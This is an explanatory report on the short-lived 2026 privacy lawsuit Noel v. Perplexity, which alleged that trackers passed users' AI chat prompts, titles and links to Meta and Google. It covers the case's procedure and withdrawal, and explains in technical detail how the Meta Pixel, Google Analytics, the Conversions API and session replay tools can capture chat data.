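# The lawsuit accusing Perplexity of sharing users' chats with Meta and Google

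## The case from filing to withdrawal

Noel v. Perplexity was a privacy lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. The plaintiff, a user of the AI search service Perplexity, alleged that the company had sent his and other users' conversations to Meta and Google without the users' knowledge. He filed the suit as "John Doe" on 31 March 2026 and withdrew it on 1 May, by then under his real name, David Noel. None of the three companies had answered the allegations, and no judge had ruled on whether they were true or whether such conduct would have broken the law.

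The allegations concerned trackers. A tracker is code from an outside company, or third party, that the owner of a site or app installs and that reports to that company what users do there. Many trackers rely on cookies, small files stored by the browser that let a company recognise the same browser on later visits. Trackers are common on news sites and in online shops, where they mostly serve to measure and target advertising. Noel objected to their use on a page where people ask an AI about their health and money, and he alleged that they sent the text of those conversations to the outside companies along with the other data.

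### The parties

Perplexity AI started in San Francisco in 2022, and investors valued it at $20 billion in September 2025. Noel's lawyers quoted that figure in the complaint, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising. People can use Perplexity's search service with or without an account. The lawyers called the product the "AI Machine" throughout the complaint.

Noel also sued Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He alleged that the two companies supplied the trackers, knew they were receiving sensitive material and did nothing to stop it, and that Perplexity received advertising and analytics benefits in exchange. He was therefore alleging a deliberate arrangement among the three companies, which is much harder to prove than a careless installation by one of them.

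Noel, a citizen of Utah, first tried to sue anonymously. He had used Perplexity both with an account and as a guest, according to PPC Land. He had asked when he and his spouse could start drawing Social Security, and how to move savings from a taxable brokerage account into a Roth IRA, a type of retirement account. He had also asked for tax advice, and about possible trades in cannabis companies' shares and the rules on share buybacks by Canadian companies.

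His lawyers came from Ahmad, Zavitsanos & Mensing, a Houston firm of roughly 60 lawyers that advertises itself as a trial firm. Joe Dworetzky, who covered the suit for Bay City News in RWC Pulse, counted 14 claims in the complaint, including invasion of privacy, wiretapping, deceit and unfair competition. He put its length at 135 pages, while MediaPost's *Perplexity, Meta, Google Hit With Privacy Suit* gives 140.

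Dworetzky also searched recent litigation and found no other suit that accused a major AI developer of this kind of tracking. Plaintiffs in California had, however, been bringing similar claims for some years against hospitals, medical practices and banks over trackers on their websites.

### The people Noel wanted to represent

Noel filed the suit as a proposed class action, meaning a suit on behalf of a large group that a court has not yet approved as a class. This approval, called certification, usually comes many months into a case. Until then, the other members of the group are not parties, have nothing to claim, and are not bound if the person who sued loses or withdraws.

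Noel sought to represent everyone in the United States who had chatted with Perplexity between 7 December 2022 and 4 February 2026 and whose information had gone to Meta or Google. This included guest users but not subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans. The lawyers explained the exclusion only in a footnote, RWC Pulse reported, saying that subscribers had agreed to different terms and conditions and that Noel himself had no paid plan. The exclusion is odd given one of the most widely reported allegations in the complaint, that "even paid users" had their conversations shared after they turned on Incognito mode, Perplexity's setting for chats that do not stay in the user's history. Those subscribers would have had to bring their own case.

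Noel proposed a second, smaller class on the same terms for citizens of California. As a citizen of Utah, he did not belong to it. Federal rules allow only a member of a class to represent it, so his lawyers would probably have had to add a Californian plaintiff before asking a judge to certify that class.

He asked for a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged tracking, and at least $5,000 for each violation of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's wiretapping law. The complaint put the total at more than $5 million and the class at more than 100 people. Those numbers are the thresholds that allow a class action into federal court under a 2005 statute, and they don't indicate how many users Noel thought the tracking had affected. Nobody produced a serious estimate of the case's value. Dworetzky uploaded the complaint to Perplexity's own chatbot and, after some pressing, got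 a possible settlement range of $5 million to $150 million, with the caveat that the outcome could fall outside it.

### One month on the docket

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) appeared within hours, on the evening of 31 March, San Francisco time. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's chief communications officer, told both Bloomberg and Bay City News, "We have not been served any lawsuit that matches this description." He said the company therefore could not verify that the suit existed or what was in it.

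Serving a lawsuit means formally delivering it to the defendant with a summons, the court's order to respond. The court did not issue summonses in this case until 17 April, so nobody could have served Perplexity in the usual way when Dwyer made his statement. What he said was correct but narrow. He neither denied nor admitted the tracking, although the complaint was already on the public docket and reporters were quoting from it.

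The other two defendants said slightly more. A Meta spokesperson pointed to a Facebook help page that bars advertisers from sending the company sensitive information, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Google told Ars Technica that businesses "manage the data they collect" and must inform users about it, and that data sent to Google Analytics does not identify individuals by default. Both placed responsibility on the company that installs the tracker, here Perplexity. Neither addressed what it had received from Perplexity's pages.

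The case went first to Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim on 1 April. The next day the court's random assignment system moved it to Judge Vince Chhabria. A magistrate judge can decide a civil case only if all the parties consent, so early reassignments like this are common and don't reflect the merits.

Noel's lawyers had asked to keep his name out of the case. Judge Chhabria refused on 3 April, in a short docket entry without a written opinion. He added that Noel could ask the court to seal particular items of tracked data, such as tax or financial information, if he thought they needed protection. Noel now had to sue under his own name or give up, and at first he continued. On 10 April his lawyers asked to file a corrected complaint. The judge agreed on 14 April, and they filed it the same day, again against all three companies. The court issued the summonses three days later.

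On 24 April, three lawyers notified the court that they were representing Meta, and two more from outside the court's bar applied to join them. Judge Chhabria admitted those two on 27 April. Meta also filed an agreement with Noel's side that gave it more time to respond to the complaint. PPC Land, which has the most detailed press account of the docket, lists no filings by Google or Perplexity in these weeks. Neither company was late, because a defendant normally has 21 days after service to respond, and even one served on the day of the summonses would have had until 8 May.

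No defendant reached that point. On 1 May Foster Johnson, one of the Houston lawyers, filed a notice of voluntary dismissal without prejudice, 31 days after the original complaint and 17 days after the corrected one. The court closed the case on 6 May. Judge Chhabria had set the first planning conference with the lawyers for July, and the case ended well before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. No court required Perplexity, Meta or Google to show what their systems had sent or received.

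### Why no judge had to approve the withdrawal

A dismissal without prejudice ends a case but leaves the plaintiff free to file the same claims again. Noel didn't need anyone's permission for one because he acted early. Under Rule 41(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in *FRCP 41 Dismissal of actions* on the legal study site Crushendo, a plaintiff can end a suit by filing a notice before the other side serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment. An answer is the defendant's formal reply to the allegations. A motion for summary judgment asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. Once the defendant serves either one, the plaintiff needs a court order or the signature of every party that has appeared in the case.

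Meta's filings of 24 April were neither an answer nor a motion for summary judgment, so they did not affect Noel's right to dismiss the case. His lawyers relied on this point in the notice, writing that he could dismiss the matter "as a matter of right". They cited Wilson v. City of San Jose, a 1997 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the federal trial courts in California. Under Wilson, as quoted in *Am. Soccer Co. v. Scre First Enterprise* on vLex, the right is absolute, and the dismissal takes effect on filing and "leaves the parties as though no action had been brought". In Commercial Space Management, the same court held that a trial judge has no discretion once such a notice is filed, and it quoted an earlier judge's remark that the defendant cannot "fan the ashes of that action into life", according to vLex.

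Under the rule's text in Crushendo's *Rule 23*, a judge must approve any settlement or withdrawal of a certified class's claims, which prevents the person who sued from trading away everyone else's rights. The requirement did not apply to Noel, who had not yet asked for certification. An earlier price-fixing case over bath and kitchen fixtures shows how strong a plaintiff's right to withdraw is at this stage. The plaintiffs there had also proposed a class, and they filed their notice of withdrawal after the defendants had moved to dismiss the complaint. The trial judge struck the notice and dismissed the complaint himself. The plaintiffs won on appeal because, according to Casebriefs' summary, such a filing "is a notice, not a motion" and takes effect automatically.

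Noel's freedom to sue again has limits. If he refiled and then withdrew by notice a second time, the rule would treat the second withdrawal as a final decision against him on the same claims. The new court could also order him to pay the defendants' costs from the first case and halt the new case until he paid. This provision appears in the text of Rule 41 that Judge Robin Rosenberg submitted for amendment in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (2024). Those costs would probably be modest, since Meta had done little beyond having its lawyers enter appearances and the other two defendants had done less. The deadlines for suing matter more, because they generally keep running if the law treats the first suit as though he had never brought it.

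### Possible reasons for the withdrawal

Noel's reasons for dropping the case are not publicly known. The passages of the notice that PPC Land quoted deal only with procedure.

Kayne McGladrey, a cybersecurity commentator whom PPC Land cited, said the withdrawal felt "tactical rather than final". He thought that courts had recently rejected similar claims because the data was not "in transit" when the third party obtained it, and that Noel's lawyers needed time to rebuild their argument around a theory from another California case, Ambriz v. Google. But that theory concerns whether a technology supplier counts as an outsider to a conversation when it is merely able to use what it collects. Whether the data was in transit is a separate question, and Noel had alleged that Meta and Google did use the data. A plaintiff can also ordinarily improve an argument by amending the complaint, and Noel's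 lawyers had just corrected theirs. McGladrey may still be right that the move was tactical, since a new suit could bring in a different lead plaintiff or go to a state court.

Noel may also have withdrawn because the court refused to let him sue anonymously. He had wanted to keep his name from being linked to his financial questions, but the court ruled against him in the first week. He continued for four weeks after that and filed a corrected complaint, so the ruling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. He may have grown less willing to continue as the case became more public.

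Noel may also have settled privately. Because no class had been certified, he could have settled his own claim without a judge's approval or public disclosure. The agreement to give Meta more time would have allowed time for settlement talks, but defendants ask for such extensions in nearly every large case, and there is no sign of a payment in the public record.

Early withdrawals are not unusual in website-tracking lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *IKEA Dodges Website Tracking Lawsuit With Voluntary Dismissal* (2026) reports that a California woman, Erin Weiler, dropped a proposed class action over Meta and TikTok trackers on IKEA's website in the last days of 2025, about two months after filing it. Her withdrawal was also without prejudice, but IKEA had already moved to dismiss her case. Noel faced no such motion when he withdrew, which makes his timing harder to explain.

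Pixel Envy's *Separate Lawsuits Claim OpenAI and Perplexity Are Sharing User Data* sensibly cautions that abandoning a suit does not necessarily mean its claims are unfounded, though dropping it does not support them either. Madeline Batt's *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (2026) concludes that the viability of such challenges remains unresolved after the dismissal. Batt is a fellow at Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies, so one might have expected her to put the case more strongly.

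### Since May 2026

Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not report that Noel has filed again, though a new suit under another plaintiff's name or in a state court could easily be missed. The only comment from Perplexity in that coverage is Dwyer's remark about service.

Other users have since sued Perplexity in separate cases. In June, a proposed class action accused the company of cutting back what subscribers to its $20-a-month Pro plan received, according to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026).

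The second case, Libiran v. Perplexity, is closer in subject. Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, two Californians, filed it on 27 November in the same federal court. It concerns a setting in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, that is supposed to control the browser's access to browsing history, as Chen (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. The plaintiffs allege that after they switched that access off, Comet kept sending the full address of every page they visited, along with identifiers for the device and the visitor. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) identifies Perplexity's own servers as the destination. Noel's case, by contrast, was about data going to Meta and Google. Libiran and Martin also have different lawyers, from the firm Edelson, according to Faisal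 (2026) in *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out*. Perplexity had not responded to those claims by the end of November, and no court has tested them.

Some websites were never updated to show the withdrawal. In June, Open Class Actions' *Perplexity AI Chat Privacy Class Action (2026)* (2026) still described the suit as at an early stage and used its old name, Doe v. Perplexity, though it correctly told users they had nothing to claim. Law360's *Noel v. Perplexity AI, Inc. et al* (2026) lists the case under the plaintiff's real name, with the number 3:26-cv-02803. That number is the same under both names, so it is the safest search term.

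## How tracking code passes a chat page's contents to Meta and Google

Meta and Google publicly explain how trackers like those in Noel's complaint work, in instructions for the developers who install them. Researchers have also recorded the same trackers running on other chatbots.

### From opening a page to a report at Meta

When someone opens a web page, the site's server sends the browser a file of text and instructions. If the site's owner has installed the Meta Pixel, Meta's tracker for websites, the file includes a few lines of code with an ID number that Meta uses to identify the owner. The browser runs this code with the rest of the page. According to *Get Started*, a Meta guide for developers, the code downloads a larger script, fbevents.js, from Meta's servers and then reports a "PageView", Meta's term for one visit to one page. Meta advises owners to put the code near the top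 of every page, partly so that it runs before a visitor can leave.

The report is an ordinary web request, like the one a browser makes to fetch a picture. The script adds data to the end of a facebook.com address, the browser requests that address, and Meta's server stores the data. The request goes from the user's device to Meta without passing through the site's own server, and nothing changes on the screen. For browsers that don't run scripts, Meta supplies an invisible one-pixel image, which gives the tracker its name. The browser sends a simpler version of the same request when it loads the image.

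In the request, the field dl holds the page's address. *Tracking Conversations*, a University of California, Davis study of 20 chatbots (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), notes that the Pixel fills this field by default. Meta says the Pixel can also collect the visitor's IP address, browser details, the previous page, the names of form fields and the labels of any buttons the visitor clicks. It does not collect what people type into a form unless the site's owner sets it up to, so a default installation should not copy a prompt from the box where the user types it. Button labels can reveal more on a chatbot than on other sites, because many chatbots suggest follow-up questions. If the site builds these as buttons, the label of the one the user clicks is their next prompt.

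Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring how people use a site, works in much the same way. Google says that by default the tool sends an event named page_view, with the page's address and title, whenever a page loads. The address again goes into a field named dl, and the title goes into one named dt. The field list in Thyngster's *APP + WEB*, a post on an analytics blog, also includes dr for the previous page's address and cid for a number that identifies the browser. Google's *Automatically collected events* lists a limit of 300 characters for a title and 1,000 for an address, so either field is long enough to hold a whole question.

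Google's advertising tags, which are separate from Analytics, help site owners learn whether people who saw an ad later signed up or bought something. They include tags from DoubleClick, an advertising company that Google bought. Like Analytics, these tags collect the page's address and title. Jazlan and colleagues traced the title of a chat on Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, to DoubleClick in a field named dt and to Google Ads in a field named tiba. A site owner who installs both Analytics and advertising tags can therefore send Google the same title twice.

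Noel's complaint, quoted by PPC Land, alleged that Perplexity's server returned code that "automatically and instantaneously" put trackers on the user's browser at the first visit, before the user had typed anything. This matches Meta's and Google's instructions. But a report sent then can contain only the address and title of the home page, because there is no conversation yet.

### Why a chat page gives away more than a shop page

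Meta's examples for developers mostly come from shops. In *Advanced*, Meta's guide to less common uses of the Pixel, a product page sends the name "Really Fast Running Shoes". The shop chose that name in advance, and the page sends the same one for every visitor. Products and hospital departments can also be sensitive subjects, but visitors to those sites can only choose from pages that someone else has written.

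A chatbot gives every conversation its own page, with its own address and a title that summarises the prompt so that the user can find the chat again in a list. On many services the address contains only a random ID, which doesn't reveal the chat's subject, but others include the user's words. LeakyLM, a 2026 investigation by researchers at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid, found that Perplexity builds a chat's address from roughly the first 30 characters of the first query. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) found that You.com, another AI search service, put the whole prompt in the address when tested in May 2026.

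Bekos and his co-authors, at Stony Brook University in New York, also worked out how trackers get the titles. An ordinary recording of network traffic shows a title leaving the browser, but not which script read it or from where. The team used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs what each script reads from a page and what it sends out. They looked for scripts that had both read the title and sent a request containing it. They did this on nine chatbots, not including Perplexity, that had passed titles or prompts to trackers in their earlier tests.

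Google Analytics read the page's title from document.title, the property where the browser stores it. Meta Pixel, which ran on five of the nine chatbots, instead called document.querySelector("title") to find the title element in the page's code, then read the text inside. Both methods return the same words and work on any web page, so nobody at Meta or Google had to write anything special for chatbots. Bekos and colleagues describe the capture as inadvertent. Their traces support that description of the trackers' design, but they can't show what people at Meta and Google knew once the titles began to arrive. Noel had alleged that the companies knew.

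The same experiments show why moving between chats triggers new reports. Many chatbots are single-page applications, which Google defines as sites that load one document and then fetch further content with scripts. When a user clicks on an older chat, the site does not load a new page, but it updates the address and the browser's history so that the Back button still works. Google Analytics counts a change in history as a new page view by default. LeakyLM found that Meta Pixel likewise sent a PageView at every change of address on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

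To see which actions cause a chat's contents to be shared, the Stony Brook team asked nine chatbots about nearby pharmacies and tried five actions in separate sessions: submitting the prompt, opening an older chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. Six chatbots passed on the prompt or the chat's title as soon as the user submitted the prompt, and all nine did so when the user opened an older chat. The numbers differ mostly because the software writes the title only after it receives the prompt, and some trackers send their first report before the title is ready. When the user reopens the chat, the title already exists. Deleting a chat triggered a report on only one service, Writesonic, where Google Analytics received the title of the chat being deleted.

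The team ran few sessions on each chatbot, a concern the paper's reviewers raised, so the exact counts might differ on another day. The explanation is more certain than the counts because it agrees with Google's own account of how page views work. Google's list of default data shows that each page view also includes the address of the previous page, so a single click from one chat to another can send Google both addresses.

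Site owners can prevent much of this. Google shows developers how to replace a page's real title with fixed text, such as "homepage". But an owner who switches off automatic page views in the site's code will still send those triggered by history changes, unless they also change a separate setting in their Analytics account. Meta's tracker sends page metadata and button clicks by default, and one extra line of code stops this. A company can therefore leak chat titles by installing a tracker and leaving the settings alone. Chat titles in Google's records would be weak evidence for the deliberate arrangement that Noel alleged, although a company that handles people's medical questions might be expected to check its settings.

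### How a report gets tied to a person

Meta and Google mainly use cookies to identify whose browser sent a report. When a browser contacts a company's server, it sends the cookies that the company stored in the browser earlier, if its privacy settings allow it. Meta tells developers that the Pixel relies on Facebook cookies to match a site's visitors to their Facebook accounts.

The complaint described two of these cookies, according to PPC Land. One, c_user, links a report to the Facebook profile of whoever is logged in on the same browser. The other, fr, also covers people who have no Facebook account, and the complaint alleged that Meta uses it to build profiles of them. Both work only if the browser sends Facebook's cookies while the user is on another company's site. Safari and Firefox have built-in protections against tracking, but Chrome had none when Jazlan and colleagues used it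 for their tests.

A third cookie, _fbp, is harder for browsers to restrict. Meta's *ClickID and the fbp and fbc Parameters* explains that the Pixel stores it under the name of the site the user is visiting. The browser therefore treats it as the site's own. Meta gives the example fb.1.1596403881668.1116446470. The first long number is the time when the Pixel created the cookie, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (here, 2 August 2020), and the last number is random. The cookie lets Meta recognise the browser on its next visit to that site, though it doesn't name the user. If one report with this value also includes identifying information, Meta can connect other reports with the same value to that person.

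Google has similar identifiers, such as the cid number in Analytics and a long-lived cookie named NID. These identify a browser, not a person by name, so everything described so far is consistent with Google's statement that Analytics data does not identify individuals by default. Bekos and colleagues call the resulting profile pseudonymous. It is no longer pseudonymous once the same company also receives the user's email address and can link it to the profile.

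Sites often send email addresses in hashed form. Meta's *Customer Information Parameters* instructs site owners to remove any spaces around the address, change it to lower case and put it through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character code. For Meta's sample address, john_smith@gmail.com, the code begins with 62a14e44. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the address, but Meta can hash the email addresses it already holds for its users and look for a match. The same address produces the same code on every site, so a company that collects hashed emails from many sites can link one person's visits across them, as Jazlan and colleagues point out, even if it never sees the address.

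A tracker can collect a user's email from the registration form and a chat's title days later, then link the two through a cookie value present in both requests. Bekos and colleagues saw this on several chatbots. AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, sent the user's email and the chat's title to Meta in a single request, which made them easier to link. Google received both from Kimi, but in separate requests with no identifier in common, so it could have linked them only by less certain means, such as the user's IP address.

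### An invented example

The following case is an illustration. The chatbot and the user are invented, and none of the values come from captured Perplexity traffic.

John Smith is logged in to Facebook in Chrome. When he created an account at chat.example, a chatbot site, some weeks ago, the site sent Meta a hashed copy of his email address and his _fbp cookie. Now he asks the chatbot on behalf of his wife, "Is it safe to take sertraline while pregnant?" Sertraline is an antidepressant. The chatbot creates a web address for the chat from the first words of the question and a random ending, then titles the chat "Sertraline safety during pregnancy". When John returns to the chat the next morning to reread the answer, the address in his browser changes and the trackers on the page send their reports.

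| Recipient | Field | Invented value | What the recipient could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | id | 123456789 | The report comes from chat.example |
| Meta | dl | chat.example/search/is-it-safe-to-take-sertraline-7Kq2 | Someone asked about the safety of sertraline, and this is where the chat is |
| Meta | page title | Sertraline safety during pregnancy | The question was about pregnancy |
| Meta | fbp | fb.1.1772359200000.1116446470 | This browser has been visiting the site since 1 March 2026, and it is the one that registered with John's email |
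| Meta | c_user cookie | 100000000000001 | The browser's user is logged in to John's Facebook account |
| Google Analytics | dl | the same address | The same as for Meta |
| Google Analytics | dt | Sertraline safety during pregnancy | The same as for Meta |
| Google Analytics | cid | 1837264510.1772359200 | The same browser sent earlier reports from this site |
| Google Ads | tiba | Sertraline safety during pregnancy | The page's subject, now in an advertising system |
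| Google Ads | NID cookie | a long random code | The same browser has used other Google services |

The address is cut off before the word "pregnant", but the page title includes it. Meta could link a question about antidepressants in pregnancy to John's name through either the c_user cookie or the email he registered with. The email link would still work if he blocked Facebook's own cookies. Google would have the same title and a code for his browser. If he were signed in to a Google account, Google's cookies might also link the title to that account.

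Neither company could tell from these fields that John was asking on his wife's behalf. An advertising system that relied on the title might label him as an expectant parent or, wrongly, as someone with depression. The fields also leave out the chatbot's answer and the exact wording of the question. To get those, someone at Meta or Google would have to open the address in dl, which works only on services that let anyone with the link read the chat. LeakyLM reports no evidence so far that trackers do this.

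### Mobile apps and session replay

Phone apps have no web pages, so trackers inside them work differently. Google offers app developers a set of ready-made components called Firebase, one of which reports what users do in the app. By default, it collects the app's version, an ID for the current screen and events such as the first launch or a move to another screen, according to Google. From this data, Google could tell that somebody had opened a chat, but not what it was about. The developer would have to add the text of a prompt deliberately, and each value in an event can hold at most 100 characters. Noel alleged that Perplexity's app sent data to Google through Firebase. The Stony Brook and Davis teams tested only websites, so their studies don't help settle that part of his case.

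Session replay tools collect far more than the Pixel does. They record visits so that the site's owner can play them back and see where people get stuck, so they copy the page's text as well as its title. Bekos and colleagues found that the script for Microsoft Clarity, a widely used session replay tool, reads the visible text and the contents of input boxes. On two chatbots, Zenochat and Writesonic, it collected the prompt from the input box before there was a title to read.

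Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into each chatbot they studied. On three of them, Microsoft's replay tool Clarity received the question and parts of the reply in plain text. From ChatOn, it received a sentence saying that pharmacies like CVS and Walgreens sell home tests. Microsoft's Copilot also uses Clarity, but the researchers saw only message IDs and the order of the messages there. A site can evidently run a replay tool without sharing the conversation. The researchers recommend masking the text or keeping such tools off chat pages.

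Noel alleged that complete transcripts of his conversations had reached Meta and Google. PPC Land's list of the trackers named in his complaint contains no session replay tool, and default reports from the Pixel and Google Analytics don't include transcripts. To get them, the companies would have needed an address that opens the chat, or text that Perplexity had chosen to send them.

### Reports sent from the company's own server

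Meta's Conversions API lets a company send such text directly from its own server to Meta's, without involving the user's browser. Meta's *Set up Conversions API as a Platform*, written for firms that manage trackers for others, compares the Pixel to airmail and the API to freight, since both deliver the same package to the same destination. Meta processes the two kinds of report alike and recommends using both at once. The company gives both copies of an event the same ID, and Meta discards one. If the copies arrive within about five minutes of each other, Meta prefers the one from the browser, according to its *Server Event Parameters*.

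When the server reports an event on a website to Meta, it must include the page's address, in a field named event_source_url, and a description of the user's browser. It can add the hashed email, the IP address and the value of the _fbp cookie. In the invented example, the chatbot's server could send Meta the address of John's chat and his hashed email, and Meta would again know who had asked about sertraline. The server could not send the c_user cookie, because browsers send that cookie only to Facebook.

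The Pixel collects a lot of data by default, but a company's server sends only what the company has set it up to send. A chatbot company's server could send almost anything, since every prompt and answer passes through it. Proof that Perplexity had sent chat text from its server would therefore be much stronger evidence of intent than a page title collected by the Pixel.

Browser-based ad blockers can't stop these reports. They block the browser from contacting known tracking addresses, and here the browser never contacts Meta. Meta lists ad blockers among the reasons reports from the Pixel go missing and offers the API as a remedy. It also recommends the API to advertisers who worry that outsiders could inspect data sent through a browser, though its examples are profit margins and the long-term value of a customer, not users' private messages. Firms that offer the API to their clients must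 give users appropriate notice and get their consent to share the data.

Refusing cookies may work where a blocker fails, if the company respects the choice. LeakyLM examined Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found that the site loads a configuration file into the browser with settings for forwarding events to Meta's Conversions API and ten other advertising and analytics services. When the researchers rejected non-essential cookies, they no longer saw signs of the forwarding to Meta. They could not observe the forwarding itself, because traffic between two companies' servers never reaches the user's computer. Noel alleged that Perplexity also used the Conversions API, but confirming or refuting that would require records from Perplexity's or Meta's servers.

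## What the complaint says was sent

Noel named five trackers in his complaint: the Meta Pixel, Google Ads, Google DoubleClick, Google Analytics and Google Firebase. His lawyers alleged that Analytics and Firebase ran inside Perplexity's mobile app, according to PPC Land. Some accounts also mention unnamed "other third parties" that received conversations.

Ars Technica posted the original complaint online. The details here come from journalists and lawyers who quoted or summarised it, most of whom wrote before Noel's lawyers filed the corrected version on 14 April. PPC Land reported the correction but not what it changed.

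Perplexity may also have used a sixth tool, Meta's Conversions API, but this is less certain. PPC Land stated as fact that Perplexity's servers used it to send reports to Meta, while Ars Technica said only that it might be present. Ars Technica's caution makes sense, given how Noel's lawyers gathered their evidence.

### Evidence from the browser

The lawyers used browser developer tools, Ars Technica reported. Chrome, Firefox and other browsers include these tools for people who build websites, but anyone can open them. One panel lists every request the browser makes while a page is open, including its address, cookies and data. To test a chatbot, someone can open the panel, ask a question containing unusual words, and search the requests to Meta and Google to see whether the browser sent those words.

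This is good evidence about trackers that run on a web page, and other people can repeat the test. It also shows that "undetectable", which Insurance Journal quoted from the complaint, is too strong for the Pixel, since the lawyers evidently detected it.

Developer tools can't record reports sent through the Conversions API, because those reports bypass the browser. They could show at most a hint, such as an event ID in a Pixel report. They also don't cover phone apps, whose traffic takes different equipment to record. Press accounts don't explain how the lawyers investigated Perplexity's app.

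A recording also covers only one browser during one session. Noel's proposed class period lasted more than three years, and Perplexity had about 20 million monthly users in the United States, as the privacy lawyer Robert Bateman noted in *Perplexity AI faces CIPA class action lawsuit over unauthorized sharing* (2026). The lawyers would have needed Perplexity's own records to show that the site sent the same data in 2023, or from most users' browsers.

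Noel's account of his own chats has a similar gap. He alleged that Meta and Google received transcripts "every time that he interacted" with the service. Nobody can record the traffic from an old chat, so unless he had kept the panel open during all his chats, he was probably inferring this from later tests. According to the Mountain View Voice, a local paper that carried Dworetzky's story, Noel also suggested that Perplexity was still using at least Meta's tracker when he sued. His class period had ended almost eight weeks earlier, on 4 February, and the paper does not explain the difference.

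### The data that Meta and Google allegedly received

Noel's most specific allegation concerned the first question in a chat. Android Authority reported his claim that the trackers always passed it on when the user was signed in, and PPC Land reported that he said the same of chats in Incognito mode. His lawyers gave the example of a "subscribed user" who asked, "What is the best treatment for liver cancer?" "Subscribed" here means that the user had an account, which could be free. According to the passage that MediaPost quoted, the browser would have sent the entire question to Meta and Google in a "full-string URL", presumably the page's complete address, including any text after the name of the site.

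The example is hard to reconcile with LeakyLM's finding that Perplexity builds a chat's address from roughly the first 30 characters of the first query. The first 30 characters of this question are "What is the best treatment for", so the address would have left out the disease. Noel's lawyers may have tested an earlier version of the site. Perplexity may also have used a longer address briefly while creating the chat, or the page's title may have carried the missing words to the trackers. The lawyers' recordings would show whether the address included the disease, since the panel displays each address in full.

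Perplexity also suggests follow-up questions, and Noel alleged that the trackers reported the ones users clicked. This is technically plausible because the Pixel collects button labels by default. Although Perplexity's software writes the questions, a click can still reveal a lot about the user. Someone who asks about liver cancer and then clicks a question about survival rates probably has a personal reason for asking. Perplexity had a commercial reason to count the clicks. In November 2024 it began testing sponsored follow-up questions with advertisers such as Whole Foods Market, according to PPC Land. But it could have counted the clicks itself without sending the text to Meta or Google.

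Perplexity also allegedly shared the email addresses that account holders used to sign up. According to the Mountain View Voice, the other identifiers in the complaint are the user's Facebook ID, IP address, and device and browser details. Noel alleged that Meta and Google could pair these with a user's name and address. The press accounts don't say whether the email addresses were readable or hashed, but this makes little difference if the recipient already has the same email address on file.

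It matters more whether Meta or Google could connect the email to the prompt through a shared cookie value or another common identifier. Noel would have needed to show this separately for each company, because Meta and Google each use their own cookies.

Noel also alleged that the trackers sent the URL of each chat. For guest users, this URL allegedly contained the opening prompt and let anyone who had it open the entire conversation. The table combines the press accounts of what he alleged for guests and for account holders.

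| Data | Guest users | Account holders |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | Yes, in the conversation URL | Yes, in full, even in Incognito mode |
| Suggested questions the user clicked | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-up email address | None to send | Yes |
| Facebook ID, IP address, device and browser details | Yes, though a Facebook ID requires a Facebook account | Yes, with the same condition |
| Conversation URL | Yes, and it opened the whole chat | Yes, but the reports do not say that it opened the chat |
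| Later typed questions and the AI's answers | Available through the link | Part of the "complete transcripts" claim, with no specific route reported |

If these allegations are right, Meta and Google had less information to identify guests but could read more of what guests wrote. Many people would expect using a service without an account to be more private.

### Whether these were "complete transcripts"

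Noel's lawyers wrote that no reasonable person would have expected Perplexity to send Meta and Google "complete transcripts" of conversations. Accounts of the complaint differ on whether these transcripts include the chatbot's replies. Batt described complete transcripts of users' messages to the chatbot, which would leave out its replies. Dworetzky, writing in the Mountain View Voice and Local News Matters, included the replies.

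The complaint's list of what the trackers captured "at minimum", as summarised by PPC Land, includes the user's opening prompt and any suggested questions the user clicked. It does not include the questions the user typed later or the AI's answers, which a complete transcript would also contain. The words "at minimum" leave room for more, but if the lawyers had a recording of the AI's answers being sent to Meta, they would surely have put it at the top of the list.

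Elsewhere in the complaint, Noel referred to "complete and partial transcripts" of his own chats. He may have counted his guest chats as complete, because a link opened them, and his account chats as partial. If so, "complete transcripts" describes what Meta and Google could have obtained, though they had received only part of it as text.

Meta can read a question sent as text directly, but if it receives only a link, it must request the page from Perplexity's server to read the conversation. A link to a chat is still far more revealing than most of what trackers collect, and the guest links are the most serious part of Noel's factual case. They are the only reported way Meta or Google could have read entire chats, including details people tend to add after the first question, such as their age, symptoms or savings. If the user later added to the chat, the same link might have shown the additions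 too. Closing the browser would not have removed the link from Meta's or Google's records.

Perplexity may have left guest chats open because guests, unlike account holders, have no password to enter before the site shows them an old chat. The allegation is easy to test by starting a chat as a guest, copying its address and opening it on another device that has never visited Perplexity. If the chat appears, anyone with the address can read it.

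That test cannot show that Meta or Google ever opened such a link. A tracking company can count page views and sort them by address without loading the pages, and it has little reason to load them all when it receives billions of reports. If either company opened a guest's chat, Perplexity's server logs would probably have recorded the time of the visit and the visitor's IP address. But a visit could have had another cause, such as Google's search engine indexing the page, so Noel's lawyers would have needed to show that it resulted from a tracker's report. Noel withdrew the case before he could demand the logs.

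To prove that Meta or Google had received the later typed questions and the AI's answers, his lawyers would have needed at least one of three things:

- a recorded browser request that contained the words
- records from Perplexity or Meta showing that the Conversions API had carried them
- server logs showing that Meta or Google had opened the link

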